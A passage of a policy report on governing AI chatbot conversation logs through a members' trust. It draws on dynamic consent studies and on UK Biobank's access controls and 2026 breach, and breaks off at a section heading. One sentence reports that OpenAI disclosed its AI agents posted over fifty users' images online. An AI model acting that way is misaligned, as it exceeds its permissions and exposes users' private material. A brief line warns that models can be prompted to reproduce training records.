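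On the same page, she can give broad consent to everything, choose to be asked each time, or choose differently for different kinds of research. She also decides how and how often the biobank may contact her, and she can ask it to stop for a while, for instance when she is ill. If she comes to object to one kind of research, she can withdraw from it and stay in the rest, whereas withdrawing under paper consent often means leaving altogether. A carer can operate the page for someone who needs help.

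Her choices then have to reach everyone who receives her data. The software attaches them to the data as machine-readable rules, called "sticky policies", and binds the two together cryptographically. A laboratory abroad that receives the data can tell that she has refused, say, commercial research. Kaye and colleagues also propose homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted, so some analyses would never expose her record.

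However, the biobank decides which options appear on the page, so participants can refuse only what it asks about. Sticky policies also depend on the recipient's cooperation, since anyone who has decrypted a file can ignore the rules attached to it. A trust that shares exported copies of chat logs could attach such rules and require recipients by contract to follow them. For the original logs, the provider would have to build the system itself.

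### What people did with the choice

The CHRIS health study, in a rural valley in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* (Pattaro et al., 2015) describes how people join. They receive a brochure at home, watch a nine-minute film at the study centre, ask an assistant questions and then fill in the consent page. The researchers hoped for 10,000 participants and had enrolled 13,393 by 2018.

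Anyone who wanted to take part had to answer yes to several of the questions. On the optional ones, 99.7% agreed to share coded data with research partners, 98.6% agreed to share it through scientific databases, and 99.7% agreed to be contacted again (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022, *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*). People differed more over what should happen if they died or lost the capacity to decide. About 86% wanted the research to continue, 9% wanted their data and samples anonymised, and 5% wanted them destroyed.

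By 2018, 22 CHRIS participants had changed a choice, half of them within 18 days of joining. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who help run the study, expect more changes as it grows, and report that participants in a 2014 survey valued being able to change their minds. But agreement rates of 99% are unlikely to carry over to chat logs. CHRIS had a medical purpose, the support of local doctors and staff who spoke the local German dialect, and an AI company lacks these advantages.

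RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, ran almost entirely online. Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The RUDY study platform*, report that two of its first 380 participants changed their consent options and one withdrew. Teare and colleagues (2017), in *The RUDY study*, attribute its success partly to the patients being "a uniquely motivated group", because many had met doctors who had never seen their disease.

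Even so, few patients attended when RUDY gave them seats on the group that managed the study week by week. Javaid and colleagues took this as a sign that weekly meetings were too demanding, and moved patients' involvement to a forum that met by evening video call. At the forum's request, the researchers added questions about fatigue, a diary of health care and a way for relatives to join. The difference between the two formats is relevant to any trust that plans a members' board.

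Researchers in Australia tested a consent website called CTRL on 600 people who already had paper or electronic consent forms on file for a study of inherited heart disease. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91 of them registered, and that 78% of those whose visits the researchers could trace logged in only once. Fifty people who had asked to be told whenever researchers shared their data received such notices. None of them logged back in, either to change a choice or to stop the messages.

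The largest test used an adapted version of CTRL in Mackenzie's Mission, a project that told couples their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 18,212 people. All of them could answer ten optional questions about who might reuse their samples and data, and 4,288 did. The rest gave broad consent on another page.

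| Study | People enrolled | Who set detailed choices | Who later changed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHRIS, 2011–2018 | 13,393 | Everyone, when joining | 22 people (0.2%) |
| RUDY, 2014–2016 | 380 | Offered to everyone | 2 people (0.5%) |
| CTRL pilot, 2020–2022 | 600 | 15% registered | Nobody |
| Mackenzie's Mission, 2019–2022 | 18,212 | 23.5% | 282 people (1.5%) |

Few people revise their choices in any of these studies. In Mackenzie's Mission, about 61% of the changes made through the website came within an hour of the first answer. Later changes clustered around events, with 42 people changing something in the week after their test result and 43 doing so after an email warned them that the website was about to close. Well-timed prompts seem to lead to more changes than just letting people log in whenever they want.

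### The page and the default decide a great deal

The layout of the website explains much of the 23.5% figure, so it does not reliably measure how many people want detailed control. The optional questions were on a separate page, below the link to the test result, and 91% of website users who made no choices never opened that page. Another 86 people, most of whom had run into technical trouble, enrolled through a different system that showed them the same questions in sequence, still marked as optional, and 87% of them answered. This group was small and not randomly assigned, but the gap is very large, and Haas and colleagues caution that broad consent may not have been an active preference.

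Of those who chose, 78% would let universities use their data, 59% governments and 34% commercial organisations. If the people who skipped the page hold similar views, a broad consent that included companies would allow a use that about two thirds of them would not have agreed to. Their views don't seem to differ, because people whom staff guided through every question said yes about as often as everyone else who answered (69% against 66%).

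Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, tested how defaults affect sharing. They randomly gave 1,246 patients at two Californian medical centres one of four forms, and the hospitals honoured the answers. On two of the forms patients ticked what they would share, and on the other two they unticked what they would not. In each pair, one form listed 18 broad categories and the other listed 59 items. Patients who had to untick were more likely to share each of the 59 items. The length of the list made little difference.

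About 73% of patients shared their data selectively, 23% shared everything with everyone and 4% shared nothing. Almost half refused to share anything with for-profit institutions. The patients had volunteered for a study about data sharing and received a $10 gift card for completing the form, so these rates cover only people who had already agreed to make a choice.

A trustee who writes the sign-up form therefore greatly influences the result before any member expresses a view. Surveys of people's stated preferences don't settle which form she should use. In *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public Towards Data Sharing for Secondary Research*, 39% of 1,510 respondents thought one consent at the start was enough, and 42% wanted to be asked every time, with the right to refuse.

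*A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions about Conduct of a Nationwide Precision Medicine Initiative® Cohort Study of Genes and Environment* randomly showed 2,601 Americans different consent arrangements. Under broad consent, 64% said they would share their data, compared with 72% to 75% under the more detailed arrangements. The gap almost disappeared when the description also promised a website listing which studies were using people's information. This suggests that some of the demand for control is a demand to know how the data is being used, which is much easier to meet.

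Few studies in the wider literature compare consent models. Kassam, Ilkina and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context*, reviewed 75 studies, of which eight dealt with dynamic consent and only seven compared one model of consent with another.

### Who takes part, and who doesn't

The evidence is mixed on whether dynamic consent favours the young and the educated. In the CTRL pilot, people who registered did not differ from the others in age or education, although men were more likely than women to respond to a later email invitation. In Mackenzie's Mission, those who set detailed choices resembled the other participants, but 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against 32% of working-age Australians. CHRIS found that older participants were less comfortable with the online system, and let people change their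 choices by telephone.

Reluctance to share varies more clearly by social group. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* describes a survey of 13,000 patients in which about two thirds were willing to join a biobank whatever the form of consent. Black respondents, people with less education or income, and people with less trust in researchers were more reluctant. Kim and colleagues found less sharing among patients with poor health literacy and among those under 60.

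This is a strong argument against a default that permits uses. If people who distrust institutions are also less likely to find the settings page, a trust that treats silence as agreement will release the logs of the people who would most want to refuse. Worried members can be hard to spot in a large trust. Only 22 couples in Mackenzie's Mission contacted the staff with questions about data. When people from those couples set choices, they said yes 26% of the time, compared with 66% for everyone who answered.

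### How often ChatGPT users ask for their data

Chatbot users already have some controls, and OpenAI publishes how often people use them. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) covers requests from users worldwide in 2024. It counts 1,633,986 requests for access to personal data, 751,976 for deletion and 76,626 for correction.

Converting these counts to rates requires the number of people who used ChatGPT that year. In October 2025, the technology news site Tech.eu reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023, so the 2024 figure lies between the two. That gives one access request for every 61 to 490 weekly users, and one deletion request for every 133 to 1,060. The share of people who made a request must be lower, since one person can send several and more people use ChatGPT over a year than in any single week.

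The counts probably leave out people who delete single chats or switch off training in their settings, which is what a worried user would most likely do first, so they are a poor measure of how many users care. But they give a trustee a rough idea of what to expect if she only tells members that a right exists. Of 100,000 members, between 200 and 1,600 would use it in a year.

OpenAI refused only 534 of the access requests and answered in less than 72 hours on average. In the Dutch trial of delegated requests, only about half of the organisations complied. A trustee might get better results by prompting members to make requests themselves with the provider's own button than by writing on their behalf. The Australian results suggest that people respond far more to a prompt at the right moment than to a link on a dashboard.

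### Why conversations are harder to sort than samples

Chatbot users add to their records every day, whereas biobank participants give blood once or a few times and decide what may happen to it. The median donor in Zaman and Hoque's sample had sent 427 messages, and sorting them into shareable and private at ten seconds each would take over an hour. Few people would do that even once, and they would have to keep sorting as they sent new messages. Members would instead have to choose by purpose ("no advertising") or by topic ("nothing about my health").

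Choosing by purpose, as the Australian and Italian systems do, is simpler than choosing by topic, which requires someone to label the messages. Suppose the pregnant woman asks for help with a household budget, mentions that she will stop work in the spring, and twenty messages later asks whether she should leave her partner. Labelling the whole conversation as finance would expose her personal disclosures, while labelling it as private would withhold a harmless budget. Labelling each message doesn't solve this, because "Could I still afford that on my own?" reveals nothing by itself but a great deal in context.

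Software could label messages by topic, but it would make errors. The provider would have to run it on the original logs, scanning every conversation for signs of illness or sex so that it could leave those messages out. A trust could run its own software on exported copies, but it would then hold the most sensitive material in one place. Topic choices are therefore best kept as a backstop for a few categories, with the software set to withhold any message whose label is uncertain.

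**Other people in the transcript.** The log about the blood test records that the woman's partner drinks. He isn't a member and has no vote, and neither broad nor dynamic consent lets her agree for him. Medical researchers sometimes solve this by asking everyone concerned. In Mackenzie's Mission, both partners had to read the material and consent separately, and RUDY lets relatives join as participants in their own right. No trust could get consent from every boss, child and former partner its members mention.

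The partner has rights under the GDPR if the log identifies him, but he probably doesn't know it exists. If he is violent, letting him find out about the log or read what she wrote about him could put her at risk, and the GDPR limits the right to a copy where it would harm other people's rights. A trust could protect him without telling him anything, by ruling that no member may release passages about identifiable people close to them. Deleting his name would not be enough, because anyone who can identify her can work out who "my partner" is. If both of them belong to the trust and disagree about releasing a passage, the trust should not release it, because a release cannot be undone.

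**Minors.** RUDY requires a parent's permission for anyone under 18, along with the child's own assent. A parent who read a teenager's chat logs before deciding would learn what the teenager told the chatbot, possibly about that parent. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes a trial in Houston that randomly gave participants in genome studies one of three consent forms, each with a different range of choices about releasing their data. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* reports that parents deciding for a child in that trial were less likely to choose public release. The safest rule for a trust is to refuse every use of a minor's logs, with no one reading them to decide, and to ask the person at 18.

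**Users in crisis.** Someone who is telling a chatbot she wants to die should not be asked about data preferences at that moment. The CHRIS question is a useful precedent because it asks people, while they are well, what should happen if they die or can't decide for themselves. A trust could ask each member at sign-up how to treat anything she writes during a crisis, with refusal as the default.

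A trust could also require a delay before any release. In Mackenzie's Mission, three quarters of the changes people made through the website came within a month of their first answers. Holding new conversations for a month would give members similar time to reconsider, which matters most for training, because a provider can't easily undo it.

### Is this too much to ask of people?

Critics of dynamic consent have long said that repeated requests tire people until they click through without reading. Kaye and colleagues reply that participants can give broad consent on the same page, ask not to be contacted, and return when they like. Haas and colleagues reported no consent fatigue in the CTRL pilot, where more than 90% of those who registered completed every step and nobody complained of too much contact. This evidence is limited because 85% of the people in the study never registered, and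 the researchers did not ask them why.

In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) object in principle to asking donors to consent to each study. They argue that a biobank can keep people informed under broad consent by telling them about every study and letting them withdraw. Giving people control over each study, in their view, means following even choices that nobody has reason to respect. Their invented donor, Melvin, rejects a study because he pressed the wrong button, or because a woman leads it. They see no duty to act on such choices, and favour systems that use health data for research unless people object.

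Their case depends on the public benefit of medical research, where it is fairly persuasive. A university study of how chatbots answer pregnant women might offer such a benefit, but advertising does not. If Melvin refuses on a whim to let an advertiser use his chats, the public loses nothing. Bruns and Winkler also point out that individual consent cannot correct biases in research as a whole, because each person has authority only over their own data. For the same reason, individual consent cannot control inferences about strangers.

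Several proposals are meant to preserve control with fewer requests. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* suggests asking for one broad consent at the start, then emailing people about each new use with a link to refuse it. The researchers knew of no one who had tried this, but CTRL's notices are similar, and no one acted on them. The recipients may have been content, or may not have read the notices.

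*Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* describes "dynamic meta consent", in which people write rules that approve or reject studies for them. A member could refuse all advertising, accept university studies and ask to review any request that concerns mental health. In *Lifting the Cage of Consent*, Esteves and Verborgh (2025) argue that case-by-case consent can't scale. They would replace it with long-term relationships of trust that software helps people manage.

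People seem fairly open to delegation. *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* (Muller, van Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of patient panel members. Respondents liked being able to change their preferences over time, but many also supported an opt-out system or an independent committee that would approve uses for them.

Asking members to approve every use of their data would therefore overburden them, and it would be unworkable for chat logs. A page of about ten questions, answered once, would be much less of a burden, and in Australia most people who were shown such a page answered it. Defaults and delegation reduce the work, but they also shift the decision to whoever writes the default. If members behaved like the users of the Mackenzie's Mission website, the default would apply to about 77,000 of the 100,000 members.

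So the default is the most important thing for members to decide together. A jury could draft it and members could vote on it every few years, with the questions placed in the sign-up sequence so that people see them. If too few members vote, the trustee should keep refusal as the default, because a member who wanted to share can still do so later.

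## How biobanks control access, and where control failed

Once members have agreed on a default, someone has to apply it to each request. A university might want logs to study how chatbots answer questions about pregnancy, while an insurer might want them to predict who will fall ill. Someone also has to make sure recipients respect the decision after they have the data. Biobanks have long done this work. UK Biobank is the most useful case because it is large, it has described its procedures in detail, and its controls failed publicly in April 2026.

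### How a request moves through UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity. According to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026), more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used its data, which has contributed to over 18,000 papers. This section's account of its access process comes from a report by its Oversight Committee, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026).

Suppose a hospital team wants to use a biobank's data to study whether poor sleep leads to heart disease. The hospital must first show a record of legitimate health research, and it cannot operate from a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. The biobank's staff check each researcher's background and screen their name with sanctions software.

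The team then applies for its project by summarising the study, stating which tier of data it needs, and confirming that the research is health-related and in the public interest. It also agrees to publish its findings and return its results. UK Biobank's epidemiologists and Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, review the application. The Access Committee can refer a difficult case to an ethics committee or to a group of participants. Companies and universities must meet the same criteria.

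Until about 2016, applicants to UK Biobank had to name a specific question and received only the data needed to answer it. UK Biobank then began accepting "hypothesis-generating" projects, which receive broad datasets to explore. This made the resource more useful, but it must have made it harder to hold researchers to their stated purpose, since almost any analysis fits an exploratory project.

If the application succeeds, the hospital signs a three-year contract called a Material Transfer Agreement, whose terms UK Biobank will not negotiate. The hospital may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell it or pass it on. It pays for access, and for storage and computing if it uses UK Biobank's own system.

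From 2012 to 2024, research teams normally downloaded a de-identified copy of UK Biobank's data, meaning one without names or other direct identifiers, analysed it on their own computers and promised to delete it at the end. More than 4,000 projects received data this way. In 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all approved researchers. The platform is a secure research environment, a computer system designed to let approved users analyse data without taking it away. UK Biobank built it mainly because the full genomes of half a million people were too large to download. In mid-2024 the platform became the default for all other data as well.

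Each year the hospital declares that it is obeying the contract and that everyone with access is on the register. Staff compare the team's papers and patents with the approved purpose and check the papers' authors against the register. The contract also allows audits. An institution that fails to report loses access, and UK Biobank can ban one that commits a serious breach.

So UK Biobank could permit or refuse uses outright, but it was much less able to check them, because most of the evidence came from the institutions it was checking.

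### What the volunteers can decide

The volunteers consented once, when they joined. That consent covers researchers anywhere in the world, in universities or in industry, as long as the work is health-related and in the public interest. A Participant Advisory Group comments on applications only when the Access Committee asks it to. The board includes representatives of the five main funders.

Volunteers can leave at any time without giving a reason. They choose one of three levels of withdrawal. The mildest ends further contact, and the strongest ends all future use and deletes their data and samples. No level lets them stay in the study while refusing one kind of user, as dynamic consent would. About 2,000 people have withdrawn fully since recruitment.

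### Disputes over purpose

In November 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had given data to insurance consultancies and technology firms, which were building tools to help insurers predict who would develop a chronic disease. In its early years the project had publicly promised to keep insurers out. UK Biobank replied that it had made the promise before recruitment began, and that the leaflets and consent forms given to volunteers allowed private companies to do health-related research.

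The reply is a reasonable reading of the consent form, but a volunteer who remembered the promise had good reason to feel misled. The test for access made the dispute likely. Predicting chronic disease ordinarily counts as health research, but insurers also do it to set prices, so a rule that names only the topic of research will allow both uses. A chat-log trust would need to specify who may not use the data and which decisions nobody may base on it, such as pricing insurance or choosing advertisements.

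In October 2024 The Guardian reported that members of a network promoting race science said they had obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank called the newspaper's claims unfounded in *A message to our participants* (2024). The Oversight Committee later acknowledged that some researchers use the data outside their approved purpose, sometimes for work that is not health research.

Few volunteers withdrew over any of this. UK Biobank counts 31 withdrawals after the insurance story and 166 after press reports about researchers in China using its data. But a volunteer who objected only to insurers could not say so without leaving, so the low numbers are weak evidence that the rest approved.

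### How the data came to be on sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer individual participants' records.

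Staff contacted the first seller, posing as buyers. The listing advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses, and the seller sent screenshots. Each project has different participant codes, so analysts could match the codes in the screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale.

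A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from another listing, and analysts traced the extract to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there blamed a temporary employee who had gained access through a registered colleague's account.

The third case remains unexplained. A screenshot pointed to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the Beijing team obtained the dataset from the seller, it turned out that UK Biobank had given it to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union anyway and may reconsider once its investigation ends.

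None of this required hacking, because researchers could export their own results, which journals need for publication, and nothing checked what those files contained. UK Biobank had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, but it believes the sellers altered the participant tables and then exported them. Newswav's *UK health data of 500,000 listed for sale in China* reported a minister's initial statement that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. The committee later described borrowed logins and a breach of contract.

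The tables held no names, addresses or NHS numbers. The technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that they could have included sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*.

By 17 April UK Biobank had written to three of the institutions and to Alibaba, and had notified the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. It asked the government for help on 20 April, and Alibaba then removed the listings and set up an automatic search for new ones. On 23 April Murray announced the incident in the House of Commons, and UK Biobank suspended its platform for every researcher, stopping analyses that were still running. It expected to reopen the platform in early May.

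UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The committee warned that the account relies heavily on what the hospitals said, and that it had little chance to verify this independently. UK Biobank's contractor obtained participant records linked to a listing, so at least some of the data offered was real.

Many volunteers learned of the incident from the news. UK Biobank sent about 313,000 emails between 28 April and 1 May, and the last of 112,000 letters went out on 7 May. The delay in telling volunteers caused more dissatisfaction than anything else. By 22 May, 158 people, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact, had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Another 109 were undecided.

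### What the reviews found

The board's Oversight Committee was not fully independent. Its members included the chairs of UK Biobank's audit, access and ethics committees, and its secretary, the general counsel, was one of the executives it interviewed. It spoke to two participants, both identified by UK Biobank's head of participant engagement. But it also hired an outside risk expert, and its findings are critical enough that these ties seem not to have softened them much.

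The outside expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the anonymous tip, since its own monitoring had missed them. The company that runs the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank began reviewing archived activity logs going back to mid-2024 only after the data appeared for sale, and it expects gaps in the logs.

UK Biobank had known for at least a year that data leaving its platform wasn't screened. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go onto the platform until screening was in place. UK Biobank was already designing an automated system, because manual checks at its scale would take more than 80 full-time staff. Meanwhile, the volunteers' other data stayed on the platform without screening. NHS England could insist on screening because it had not yet handed over the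 GP records, whereas the volunteers had handed over their data years earlier.

medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical confidentiality, had also noticed the gap. In March 2026, a month before the tip-off, it complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it.

The older downloads may be a bigger problem than the listings. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before August 2024, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it when their contracts ended. About 1,200 other projects still held copies lawfully in April 2026, and the last of them have until April 2027 to delete theirs. Researchers also publish participant data by accident when they post analysis code on public sites such as GitHub. medConfidential (2026) says that UK Biobank has "lost control of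 their dataset" and has had to send legal takedown requests to the companies that host the files.

How much harm this could do depends on whether anyone can identify the participants. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that person's help. Rocher and Morley reply that individuals are often vulnerable to being identified, and accuse UK Biobank of playing down the exposure. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because someone who identified a participant would have little reason to report it. The committee found a "lack of hard evidence" on the question and recommended outside research.

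Its other recommendations include telling the board of an incident within 24 hours, contacting all participants on the same day, creating a dedicated security team, removing old copies and auditing the results, and considering tougher sanctions. The board accepted all nine.

### Reopening with an airlock

On 2 July the British government issued guidance for the organisations it funds that hold human genomic data. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) covers how they should decide on access, how approved users should reach the data, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. It expects them to use secure environments, restrict international access and follow the "Five Safes", according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The Five Safes are a checklist from Britain's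 statistics office that covers the data, the projects, the people, the setting and the outputs. UK Biobank already said it followed the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed only a review of researchers' publications. That review could not have caught the exports, because someone stealing data does not publish research from it.

The new control is an airlock, a checkpoint that holds each file until a check confirms that it contains no participant records. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a phased return from September and told researchers in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that at first they would not be able to take anything out. Staff would then check a limited number of result files by hand, with an automated system to follow by early 2027. Only teams and institutions that had done their training, filed their reports and deleted data from finished projects would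 get back in. According to *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank also planned to block uploads from untrusted sources and needed approval from the bodies that supply health records.

The platform did not reopen in September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security firm had found the platform secure and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the NHS data bodies. In late November the University of Manchester invited researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening, the new platform and "what can be taken off it" (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026). UK Biobank had also stopped accepting new projects and aimed to start again in late 2026.

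Researchers who had followed the rules lost access for more than seven months because of the breach, and some reported missed thesis deadlines. But making access depend on deletion is stronger than the reminders UK Biobank had been sending, because institutions that want to keep using the data now have a reason to respond.

### Checks that do not rely on the researcher's word

Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2026, that approval before access is not enough. Inoue calls the traditional review "trust-based" and uses the UK Biobank incident to show its limits. Inoue is concerned about data moving out of approved research into places the reviewers never considered, and does not object to data sharing, companies or international projects as such.

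Inoue proposes supplementing the initial review with oversight that is proportionate to the risk and continues for as long as the data is in use. Under this proposal, technical safeguards such as audit logs would be tied to institutions that are visibly accountable to the public for what happens later.

The proposal is sensible, but UK Biobank already had some continuing oversight, including annual declarations, comparisons of papers with approved purposes, and monitoring by the platform's operator. Most of these controls checked registered researchers and relied on their institutions to tell the truth. By the hospitals' own accounts, the people who exported the data at Second Xiangya and Tongji were not registered, so more frequent declarations would not have caught them. An airlock would probably have stopped them, because it examines each file regardless of who sends it.

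Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* shows that the check is feasible. This newer British health study lets nothing leave its secure environment until a qualified staff member approves it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, thought UK Biobank's most important change was ending downloads of participant records, because it "addresses the structural vulnerability that was built on trust".

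An airlock can miss misuse by an approved user, who could run a forbidden analysis inside the platform and export a result that contains no personal records, such as a formula for predicting which customers will become ill. The airlock would let the result through unless the checker also compared it with the approved purpose. A summary of a letter to *Nature*, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), notes that secure platforms cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users. The letter calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate sanctions.

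### A biobank run by patients' families

Some biobanks give participants much more power. Sharon and Patrick Terry founded PXE International in 1995 after learning that their two children had pseudoxanthoma elasticum, a rare inherited disease that damages the skin, eyes and blood vessels. Researchers were collecting blood from affected families separately and not sharing it. The Terrys' group set up its own blood and tissue bank and required researchers who wanted samples to agree to share the rights to any discovery.

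Researchers identified the gene in 2000. Sharon Terry became a co-inventor on the patent, and the group gained a say in who could use the patent, so it could push for an affordable genetic test. UK Biobank's volunteers have never had comparable influence over what researchers do with their results.

The group's members had the advantages that made RUDY's patients so engaged, including a shared disease and a strong interest in the research. Determined parents also led the group, so it is better evidence of what an organised group can obtain than of what a large membership would choose. The researchers accepted the terms because the families controlled scarce samples, and organisation alone would have achieved little if the researchers had already had them.

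### What carries over to chat logs

An AI provider already has the pregnant woman's conversation, so it never has to apply for it as the hospital team did. UK Biobank's experience with downloaded copies is therefore a better guide to what a trust would face than its access committee. Once a university had a copy, UK Biobank relied on a contract, a yearly declaration and a promise to delete. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service* argues that little effective oversight remains once data leaves its original controlled environment. Hundreds of institutions failed to confirm deletion, even though UK Biobank's researchers wanted future data and had reputations to protect. A provider would have less to lose from ignoring a trust.

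| Biobank tool | Exported copies that a trust holds | The provider's original logs |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted purposes | The trust applies it to every request | Binding only through a contract or the law |
| Access committee | Can refuse, and the applicant gets nothing | The provider has no need to apply |
| Fee | Researchers pay for access | The provider already has the logs, and would pay only for a permission it needs |
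| Secure research environment and airlock | The trust can run both | The provider would have to admit an outside checker to its own systems |
| Separate codes for each project | Help to trace a leak | Do not reveal how the provider uses logs internally |
| Ban | Cuts off future data | New conversations keep arriving unless members leave |

The list of purposes is the biobank control that best suits a trust for AI conversation logs, because the trust can write one without holding any data. It can use the list to decide which of the provider's uses members should object to, and could publish it so that people can judge the provider against it. The insurance dispute suggests that the list should be specific from the start.

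Fees and bans lose most of their force against a chatbot provider, because it gets its next conversations directly from the trust's own members. A ban hurts a hospital because the hospital can get its next dataset only from UK Biobank.

Secure analysis deals well with the problem of exported copies, and chat logs need it even more than medical tables do. UK Biobank leaves unedited free text out of the health records it releases, among other precautions, because a doctor's notes may reveal who the patient is. Chat logs are almost entirely free text, so by that standard a trust could not release them, even with the names removed, and researchers would have to analyze them within a secure system.

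The airlock would also need different rules. UK Biobank asks researchers to suppress very small counts in published results, but researchers studying conversations will want to publish quotations. One sentence about a blood test and a partner's drinking could let a friend recognise the woman. The trust could allow only paraphrases, or ask the member before releasing a quotation. A model trained on the logs would also count as an output. The Oversight Committee warned that someone might prompt a model trained on participant records into reproducing those records.

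Employing checkers need not be prohibitively expensive. UK Biobank had 28,582 researchers to notify when it closed its platform, so 80 checkers would be about one for every 360. At that ratio, a trust with a few hundred users would need one checker, though it might need more because reading conversations takes longer than checking tables.

But holding copies still exposes a trust to theft and court orders, so it makes sense mainly for trusts whose members want to support research.

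A trust could hold the data and control access to it, as UK Biobank does, but only for future conversations, by running its own chatbot on a model it hosts. Members' messages would then go to the trust first, and companies would have to apply to the trust for them. But members would have to give up the chatbot they already use, and their old conversations would stay with the provider.

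## How a trust's decision would apply to model training

Most members will stay with the chatbot they already use, so the trustee has to get the provider to carry out their decisions about training inside its systems. Timing matters more for training than for most other uses of the logs. The provider can easily leave a log out before a training run starts, but after the run, the log has helped adjust billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody has an easy way to reverse that.

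Suppose the trust's 100,000 members refuse to let the provider train on their conversations, except to build software that recognises when a user is in danger.

### From a log to a released model

Developers train a chatbot in two phases. During pre-training, software adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well across a very large amount of text. During fine-tuning, developers refine the model on much smaller sets of examples, such as conversations with good answers. Four Canadian privacy regulators examined how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of the pre-training text came from public websites. OpenAI used only a subset of users' conversations, and it used them for fine-tuning.

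To train a model on conversation logs, the provider first selects which conversations to use. If the trust refuses, the provider only has to mark the members' accounts and skip them, as it already does for users who have opted out. The exception for people in danger needs a separate mark for each purpose, which most settings don't offer. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the published policies and settings of five chatbot services in February 2026. Providers often ask users to help "improve" the model, which can cover training new models, fine-tuning, building safety filters and general product development. A member can check her own setting but cannot see which conversations the provider selected.

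The provider then removes identifying details. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it separates conversations from accounts before training on them, and uses its own software to mask names, phone numbers and similar identifiers. This protects users, but it also means the trustee must ask for a conversation to be removed before this step, because the provider cannot easily find it once it has no account attached.

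Masking also leaves personal details in the log. Without her name, the pregnant woman's log still describes someone ten weeks pregnant whose partner has started drinking again. A trust that wanted to limit training could ask the provider to drop every conversation about health. Outsiders could check this stage more easily than the others, because an auditor could run invented conversations through the filter and check the output without reading real users' logs.

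People rate some conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Some of these reviewers work for contractors. To carry out a trust's refusal, the provider would have to keep members' logs away from these reviewers. But Google also has people read chats to investigate abuse, even when a user has turned training off, and the other providers reserve similar rights. A trust could probably limit this safety review but not forbid it.

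Some of the records needed to check this already exist. OpenAI logs all access to users' content, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, but outsiders cannot read those logs. An auditor would also need records of what the company's software did with the data. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted more than fifty images from ChatGPT users online.

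Fine-tuning software processes the chosen examples in small batches. In the simplest version, it compares the model's prediction of each word with the word in the example, then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to bring its predictions closer to the example. A refusal has to arrive before this starts, and it has to cover both the log and any material made from it. A reviewer's improved answer to the blood test question may describe the woman's situation even if the provider drops her own words. Under Google's notice, users' Gemini settings do not control the use of their chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. The trust would need to specify whether its refusal covers such by-products. Nobody outside the provider can currently see what data went into a training run.

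After release, the provider can still block certain answers, leave the logs out of the next model and retire the current one. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama, it cannot recall the copies. Release is the only stage that outsiders can observe directly, since anyone can question the model.

### What providers do by default

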